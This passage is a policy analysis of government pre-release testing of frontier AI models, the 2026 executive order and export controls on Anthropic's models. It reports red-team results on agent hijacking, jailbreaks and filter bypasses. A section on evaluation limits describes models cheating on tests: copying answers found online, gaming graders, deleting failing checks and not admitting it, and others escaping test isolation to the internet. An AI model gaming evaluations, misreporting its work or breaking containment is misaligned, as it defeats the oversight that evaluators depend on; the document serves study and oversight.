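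The effort put into an attack matters as much as how often it is repeated. The strongest standard attack hijacked the Claude agent in 11% of cases, while the best attack that American and British testers developed specifically for that model succeeded in 81%. A low success rate for a fixed set of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a product is secure. A later public competition supports this. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model.

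### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest practical benefit of the agreements so far came in 2025, when government testers found security flaws in American products and the companies fixed them.

In July of that year, CAISI's staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a skilled attacker could, in some circumstances, have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. Its staff then combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

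This worked well because the tester had skills in both ordinary computer security and AI, and because the company could make the repair itself. The company's interests and the government's are also closest on this kind of problem. OpenAI had strong reasons to fix a flaw that would let criminals into its customers' accounts, and it could advertise the repair afterwards. The case is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that it should delay a profitable product.

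In a longer collaboration with OpenAI that began in May 2025, Britain's institute tried to get past the safeguards meant to prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some guardrails removed, access to unreleased safeguards and details of how they worked. The two teams met roughly every week, and the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, the testers found that getting past the whole system required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

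Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both institutes. The institutes attacked several versions of the filters that screen requests to and answers from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The testers found ways to disguise forbidden requests, as well as general methods of getting round the filters. Anthropic then changed the design of its safeguards and improved particular filters. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes the improvements at both companies to the evaluations, and the companies say the same.

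### Testing Chinese models

The institute also tests models with public weights, which requires no agreement. These tests help officials estimate how soon a dangerous ability in an American laboratory will become available to everyone.

CAISI published its first large evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. It used 19 tests to compare three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents running on the American models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with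 8% for the American models.

Lutnick announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". Readers who suspect that CAISI looked for that answer can take some reassurance from its later publication of a result that favored a Chinese model on cost. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When it tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the Chinese model cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026).

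The same evaluation is a good argument for independent testing. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, while DeepSeek chose which tests to report.

To combine scores from different tests, CAISI uses a method designed for human exams. It gives each model an ability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ, choosing the values that best fit the models' successes and failures. The predicted chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the ability levels to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On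 a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's predicted chance of success is about 93%.

#### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the institute published its evaluation a month later. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
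|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning browser flaws into exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it came out. Its overall ability matched that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. So by June, about four months after Opus 4.6 came out, anyone with enough hardware could run a model roughly as good at hacking, though Mythos was still far ahead.

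GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how people phrased their requests. It refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. It also gave more help with sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It did better against hijacking, where none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded.

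CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run for ordinary customers, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, which made the comparison of safeguards somewhat uneven. This was still reasonable, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters. They can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, so CAISI treated the GLM-5.2 results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model.

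#### Kimi K3

The gap kept changing. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. American and British testers published their results on 23 July, so defenders expected to have a few days' notice before anyone could download the model.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same test of browser exploits, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, which the best American models achieved for about half of the 41 flaws. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

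The simulated network had a deliberately built-in path for an attacker, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that, if someone told it to and gave it a way in, Kimi K3 could on its own attack small, poorly defended company networks, which many businesses have.

Differences of two or three points in these scores do not mean much. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the exploit test in the evaluation of Kimi K3, but CAISI had reported 21.4% earlier that month.

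### What limits the tests

#### Models that cheat

An AI agent with access to tools can sometimes get the right answer by cheating. In late 2025, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, presented the institute's study of how often this had happened in its own tests. The team built a tool that used a language model to search old test records for cheating, and people checked each successful case it found.

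Some models looked up answers online during testing. The Cybench challenges come from past competitions, and former competitors have published their solutions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 submitted a flag it had found on the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did the same. On a test of repairing old software, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the program to see how someone else had fixed it.

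Others satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It flooded the server with data instead, and the grader counted the resulting crash as a success. On five of 498 software tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed with changes that would be unlikely to work as real repairs, such as removing a failing check.

Successful cheating was rare on most tests, and a few cases among hundreds hardly change a score. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model in one comparison tried to guess flags on Cybench, but none guessed correctly. Hamin and Edelman's team was searching old records and may have missed some cases.

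Cheating usually makes a model look more skilled than it is. But in hacking tests, it can also be a sign that the test is too narrow, because a model that crashes a server through a flaw the examiner didn't have in mind is just as useful to a criminal who wants the server to crash.

The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, the news site CyberScoop reported on a British government study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat on hacking challenges, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to monitor what a model does during a test rather than rely only on its own account.

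The tests also need closer monitoring to be safe. OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026 in which its models, running with reduced safeguards in outside evaluators' hacking tests, went beyond the intended boundaries and reached the public internet. Testers learn the most about a model's abilities from versions with reduced safeguards, but those versions can also do the most damage if the isolation fails.

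#### Too little time

US AISI and UK AISI said they had a limited period of access to o1 for their evaluation, and they used part of it to make the model work properly with their software. UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available, and that only two of its hacking tasks were at expert level.

Customers have much longer with a model than government testers do. Millions of people may use it for a year, and some of them will find instructions or tools that make it perform better than it did for the government. A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if testers don't find one, they may not have looked long enough. The length of access before release is therefore one of the most important terms of the agreements, and NIST has not disclosed it.

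#### Abilities that outgrow the tests

In December 2024, o1 solved 45% of Cybench with ten attempts per challenge. A year later, CAISI published a score of 73.5% for GPT-5, although the two evaluations may have counted attempts differently. By July 2026 CAISI listed Cybench as a "historical" test and had moved on to harder ones.

The same thing has happened in other subjects. All four models scored at least 97% on the mathematics test in the table above, so the test can no longer distinguish an ordinary model from an exceptional one. An official who relied on it would see no difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, though Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits.

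Tests with public questions also become less useful over time because the questions and answers can end up in training data. Evaluators have responded by keeping their questions secret. For example, CAISI wrote a private test of models' ability to rewrite programs and used it in the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations. GLM-5.2 was far behind GPT-5.5 on this test, but only about six points behind on a well-known public test of software engineering.

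### New tests with hidden questions

The government is now building more tests of this kind. On 27 July 2026, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on data that nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST describes it as a "sequestered testbed", meaning that the models' developers have no access to the test data. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the platform for researchers. It could make ordinary measurements of AI more trustworthy, but NIST's description gives it no role in warning other agencies about dangerous models.

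DualChem, a chemistry test published on 28 October 2026, is more relevant to a warning channel. Scale AI developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with the institute, which chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 questions, on subjects such as designing and making molecules, that could come from a legitimate chemist or from someone planning to hurt people.

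Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They were worse at judging risk than at chemistry. Their assessments of how serious a question's possible misuse was often differed from those of experts, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk grew and the benefit shrank, but found no such pattern.

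These results suggest that current safeguards handle ambiguous requests poorly, which a careful criminal would probably make. They do not measure how much more a person could accomplish with a model's help. A model's answer may only repeat a textbook, or it may be wrong, which could make it useless or even dangerous to the person who follows it. To measure the effect of a model's help, researchers would have to compare people who use a model with people who don't, preferably on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

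Scale also has a commercial interest, since it builds testing systems for companies and governments. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government wanted. The institute has a small budget and will probably need such help, but its own staff should still check the questions and the grading. Otherwise, it will depend on a contractor for the evidence behind its warnings.

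### Where later reports have to take over

Testing a model before release is most valuable for finding out what someone trying to misuse it could do with it. Testing can also show whether the model offers more than people can already get elsewhere, and where its safeguards are weak. Officials can use this information while the developer still has time to change the model and others have time to prepare.

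Testing cannot show what people will do with a model. In their evaluation of o1, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that observing how attackers and defenders use models after release would give better evidence of the real effects of the abilities they had measured. A model with a modest score may do more harm than one with a high score if a criminal group builds its business around the first and the developer of the second catches most attackers. Developers can distinguish such cases by examining their usage records.

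Products also change after testing. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested lacked some of the public version's safeguards and used tools less well than a more polished version might have. A developer can update a model at any time, and customers can connect it to their own email, databases or machinery. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand how the product worked, but they found its two flaws while attacking the released version. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration could be more valuable than single tests before release.

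Testing reveals even less about thefts and accidents, because a tester studying a model in March cannot know that someone will copy its weights in June. The developer would have to report the theft separately. NIST said that the 2026 agreements "support information-sharing" and allow testing after release, but its announcement does not mention usage records, thefts or incidents.

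## How did the 2026 executive order and export controls change the channel?

In spring 2026, a developer that wanted the government to examine a new model before release went to the institute. By August, the White House, the NSA and the Commerce Secretary held most of the power over such models, and companies had learned that the government could take a model off the market within hours. The change began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

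### Section 3, clause by clause

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) and a voluntary framework for developers to show their models to the government.

Clause (a) covers the benchmark, which measures only how good a model is at hacking. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. The White House text is unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, rules on each model, or both.

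Secrecy keeps developers from training a model on the test questions and foreign hackers from learning which skills worry the NSA most. But it also means that a company can't be sure from its own tests whether its model is covered, and nobody outside government can check that the NSA treats every company alike.

Clause (b) covers the framework. A developer that chooses to take part can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
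- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the company's partners, although many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Thirty days is the maximum, and Trump set no minimum, so a company that offered three days would still be taking part.

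The joint choice of partners addresses a problem from April, when Anthropic alone decided who would get Mythos and CISA received only a briefing. In section 2, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Companies choosing their own partners tend to miss such organisations.

Clause (c) is a disclaimer. Nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

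#### What changed after May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead", apparently America's lead in AI.

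The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed order was otherwise much the same as the draft. He expected companies to keep fearing that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

Thirty days is probably enough to measure a model's hacking ability, since testers completed a first assessment of Kimi K3 in a week. But it is much too short to fix the vulnerabilities that a model like Mythos finds, as the backlog among open-source maintainers showed.

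#### Where the institute stands

The institute does not appear in section 3 of the order. The lead agencies must consult its parent, NIST, among others, when they design the benchmark and the framework. The May draft named NIST's director for this role, but the signed order names the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director. The NSA's director does not have to consult either official about the determination itself.

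This gives the institute, the agency with the most experience of testing unreleased models, only a peripheral role in the process. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the institute to have a larger role because the leading companies had already agreed to share information with it, according to a news report reposted by Simple News Channel (2026). The report added that the NSA had no such relationship with them. The NSA did have some experience with the companies' models, because it had been using Mythos since April and its specialists had reviewed the institute's tests of o1. But it had no standing agreements with developers and did not regularly work through results with their engineers, as the institute did.

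The NSA's advantages are its classified networks and its knowledge of what foreign hackers can already do. Having the institute run the tests and the NSA judge what the results meant for national security would have used both advantages. The agencies may still work that way in practice, but the order does not require it.

#### What a hacking benchmark leaves out

A model could give excellent advice on making a pathogen, or deceive its testers, and still fall below the threshold. The TRAINS Taskforce also looks at biological risks, but a high score on its tests does not make a model "covered".

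The gap may matter less than it seems for the largest general-purpose models. Mythos became good at hacking through general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a model that is unusually capable in biology will often be good at hacking too. Officials who have a covered model for 30 days could also test it for other dangers, if the developer's terms allow it. The gap is wider for specialised tools, such as a program that designs viruses but can't write an exploit.

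The order also gives developers no place to report a theft or an accident. A related memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June comes closer to providing one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The research service thought this work could include information sharing and joint testing.

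### Anthropic's two models

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it.

A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak that might let attackers use Fable 5 for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies its computing power.

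At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the other model in the same generation. The requirement applied worldwide, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

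*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out both sides' accounts three days later. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials the jailbreak. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon and presented the letter as a reluctant last resort.

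Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor software flaws. The company said the government had known about those flaws before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The dispute is about how much the jailbreak unlocked, and neither side published enough for an outsider to judge. Two months earlier, Anthropic itself had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, so the government had good reason to worry about a way around the safeguards on its public successor and to respond urgently. Officials also had no agreed procedure to follow, because the framework under the new order was not due for another seven weeks.

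Other facts made the response look less neutral. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. The government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. In July, Bureau of Industry and Security head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

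Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his letter cited Anthropic's "significant progress" and its promise to work with the government on release protocols. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after the letter that imposed them. The models returned on 1 July.

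### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The company showed federal officials its plans and what the model could do. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

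The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder, citing The Information. The order describes choosing partners together, which is much looser than customer-by-customer approval.

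OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news". In its announcement, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the public waited 13 days for the model.

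The request to OpenAI is some evidence that the government's concern went beyond its quarrel with Anthropic. Officials restricted OpenAI's model too, although the company had no comparable feud with the administration. They were gentler with OpenAI, perhaps because it agreed and nobody was using the model yet.

### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been completed by the 1 August deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July. More than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House on 4 August to go through the framework.

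The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings. The table compares the order with their accounts, mainly as Axios reported them.

| | Order of 2 June | Framework, as described in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which has a clear definition |
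| Models with public weights | No exemption | Excluded |
| Stage | Developers can ask about models under development | As close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director makes the determination | Officials from several offices, with no single one in charge |
| Handling | Rules to protect secrets and limit insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
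| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | Unknown, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

Some of this may have changed since. Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

"National security risks" seems to cover more than hacking. If officials read it that way, they could ask for a model because of the information it can provide about pathogens, which would close the largest gap in the order. But the phrase is undefined, so developers can't tell whether that reading is intended.

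Testing nearly finished models gives more realistic results, because testers get a version close to what customers will use. But the warning comes late, and a company may already have been using the model internally for weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The limits on employees' access might partly address companies' internal use of unreleased models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted them as restricting use of the model by a company's own staff during the review. If so, the restriction would apply only in the last month before release. The leaked wording is short enough that it could also refer to government employees.

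#### Open models

The exclusion of open models is the strangest feature. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the aim is to examine dangerous models while there is still time to act, American open models need the review more than closed ones.

A practical argument against reviewing open models is that the most capable ones are Chinese, and a voluntary American review was never going to include them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said such a review was not "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Reviewing only American open models would slow them down while Chinese ones went straight to the public.

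Companies disagreed about who gained from the exclusion of open models. Some thought it would help developers trying to catch up with the leaders, because those developers would face fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. The exclusion may be temporary. According to the Daily Signal, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

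### Did export law support the letter?

The Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. These notices, known as "is informed" letters, take effect immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But Commerce had never used them to control access to an AI model.

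Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

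The second ground is a poor match for what he ordered, because a rule about a few named countries doesn't obviously justify a licence requirement for a Canadian or Japanese user. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person worldwide.

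The first ground has no such list of countries, so the harder problem is whether using a model counts as an export. When a customer in Toronto sends a request, a computer run by Anthropic processes it and returns an answer, but the weights never leave Anthropic's control.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This rule fits a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the weights, but it fits an ordinary customer badly because the bureau has said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

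The House seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

One of the government's two possible replies is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, the government could argue that access to the answers is similar to access to the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary programs. With a lot of work, an expert can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner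 in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein suggested the other reply, that a model's instructions for building a hacking tool might themselves be controlled, since the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. This is probably the government's best argument, because each answer does reach the user. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify controlling whole models, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

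On balance, the law supports a control on the weights much more strongly than it supports the ban on foreign customers. A control on the weights alone would have left the public models running, but it might have locked out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

A court may never decide whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it set aside, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A company whose main product is offline can't wait for a court to rule, so a letter with a doubtful legal basis can have nearly the same effect as a legally sound one.

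### Is this de facto licensing?

Critics say the government now in effect licenses AI models. Lee (2026) drew that conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* on 29 June, when GPT-5.6 was still waiting for approval. After Anthropic's models disappeared, he wrote, it was unclear whether the government had singled out one company or adopted a policy for the whole industry. He concluded from OpenAI's case that the policy was industry-wide.

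Adam Conner made the argument most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepted that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but argued that the government now sets the standards for a powerful model and decides who may use it early and when the public can have it. Any company considering whether to decline, he wrote, has seen what happened to Anthropic. He also described how a president could abuse this power, for example by giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other.

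People elsewhere on the political spectrum reached conclusions similar to those of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House considered a model a security risk.

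The letter to Anthropic probably did not contradict clause (c) as a matter of law, though Conner called it a stark contradiction. Trump wrote that nothing *in section 3* authorises a licence, so officials can't use the order as the legal basis for one. He did not promise that the Commerce Department would not use its other powers. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which Lutnick used. This is little comfort to a developer, who cares much more about whether the government can stop a release than about which statute it uses.

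The administration's security case is also stronger than the phrase "de facto licensing" suggests. A model that can turn software flaws into attacks gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, so it is sensible to let banks and power companies use it for a few weeks before criminals can. Anthropic chose to do this itself in April. Officials asked OpenAI to do something similar, and the delay was short. Conner conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. But he wanted outside assessments and protection against political favouritism, neither of which came with the letter.

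"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI waited for permission to serve each customer and then to serve everyone. It had a legal right to refuse, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cited a source who said officials had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval.

The August framework is harder to classify because its known terms don't establish what happens if a company declines a review or releases a model over officials' objections. The framework is voluntary if the company faces no consequences, but it is in effect a licensing system if the company then receives a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

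Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order could become a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Congress could address both complaints by making reviews compulsory and giving companies published criteria, a deadline for the government's answer and a right to appeal. Developers would formally have less freedom than they do now, but they would know much better what to expect.

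### Should a company that reports a danger expect help or a restriction?

Judging by June 2026, it should expect some of both. OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do and received a 13-day restriction. Anthropic had told the government about Mythos and warned the public. According to its side, it had also tested Fable 5 with officials and obtained their approval. It still had to withdraw the model three days after launch. If that account is right, approval under this system offers very little protection against a later reversal.

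The reported trigger for Anthropic's troubles was a jailbreak that Amazon found and took to the government, not Anthropic's own openness. The same thing would have happened if Anthropic had hidden all its test results. A developer's customers, investors and rivals all test its models, so a company that conceals a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard risks someone else reporting it first. Officials would then hear only the other side's description of the problem.

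The incentives therefore still favour telling the government about test results. A strong hacking score is also hard to hide from officials who will soon have the model, and a company that raises it early can help plan the release. OpenAI kept around 20 customers throughout its delay, while Anthropic lost all of its own for two weeks.

Developers now have less incentive to find and report flaws in safeguards. Suppose an engineer finds a jailbreak in a model that millions of people already use. Before June, calling the institute would probably have led to a technical discussion and perhaps help with the repair, as when OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Now the engineer's managers have to consider that the call could lead to the product being taken off the market. They may decide to repair the flaw without telling anyone, even though other companies' models could have it too. They might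 also look less hard for such flaws, and the government would have no way of noticing.

This is made worse because Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, is also in charge of the institute. Nothing in the reported history suggests that the institute's staff supplied the evidence for the letter, but a cautious lawyer can now cite this case when advising a client on how much to tell them.

Companies also want to know what they get in return. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts that developers would volunteer their models with so little clarity about the trade-offs. The Congressional Research Service saw closer cooperation on security as a possible benefit, and more probing questions about a model's design and training data as a possible drawback. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies took part because they wanted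 to be in the government's "good graces". That motive also encourages them to present their models in the best light.

The government could improve the channel by announcing in advance how it will respond to a report. For instance, a developer that reported a jailbreak and blocked it within a set number of days could keep its model on sale, while one that left a serious jailbreak open would face a restriction. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent suggests that a short deadline is realistic for some problems. The standard would have to depend on how much damage a jailbreak allows, because a model that nobody can jailbreak is, according to Reddie, unattainable. Someone both sides trust would have to measure the potential damage before the government acted.

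## What legal protection does sharing need?

Before a developer reports a dangerous finding, one of its lawyers will usually read the draft. The letter that took Anthropic's models offline gave such lawyers a new reason for caution, but most of their worries are older than AI:

- a rival could obtain the company's trade secrets through the government;
- a journalist or competitor could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records;
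- a regulator could use the report to restrict or punish the company;
- someone harmed by the model could use it as evidence in a lawsuit;
- if developers share the finding with each other, customers or the government could accuse them of conspiring against competition.

Officials also fear that a reply to the company might reveal classified intelligence, and that someone could learn to make a toxin from a leaked file of dangerous prompts.

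Congress has dealt with these problems one at a time, mostly in laws written before advanced AI models existed. To see how these laws fit together, suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can find flaws in the software that power companies use to run the grid. In a draft report, the developer describes two flaws in a named product and includes a working attack on each. It states that the model found serious flaws in six of the ten products tested, and includes the prompts and tools the testers used. It also explains how it trained the model and when it plans to release it.

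### The 2015 cyber law

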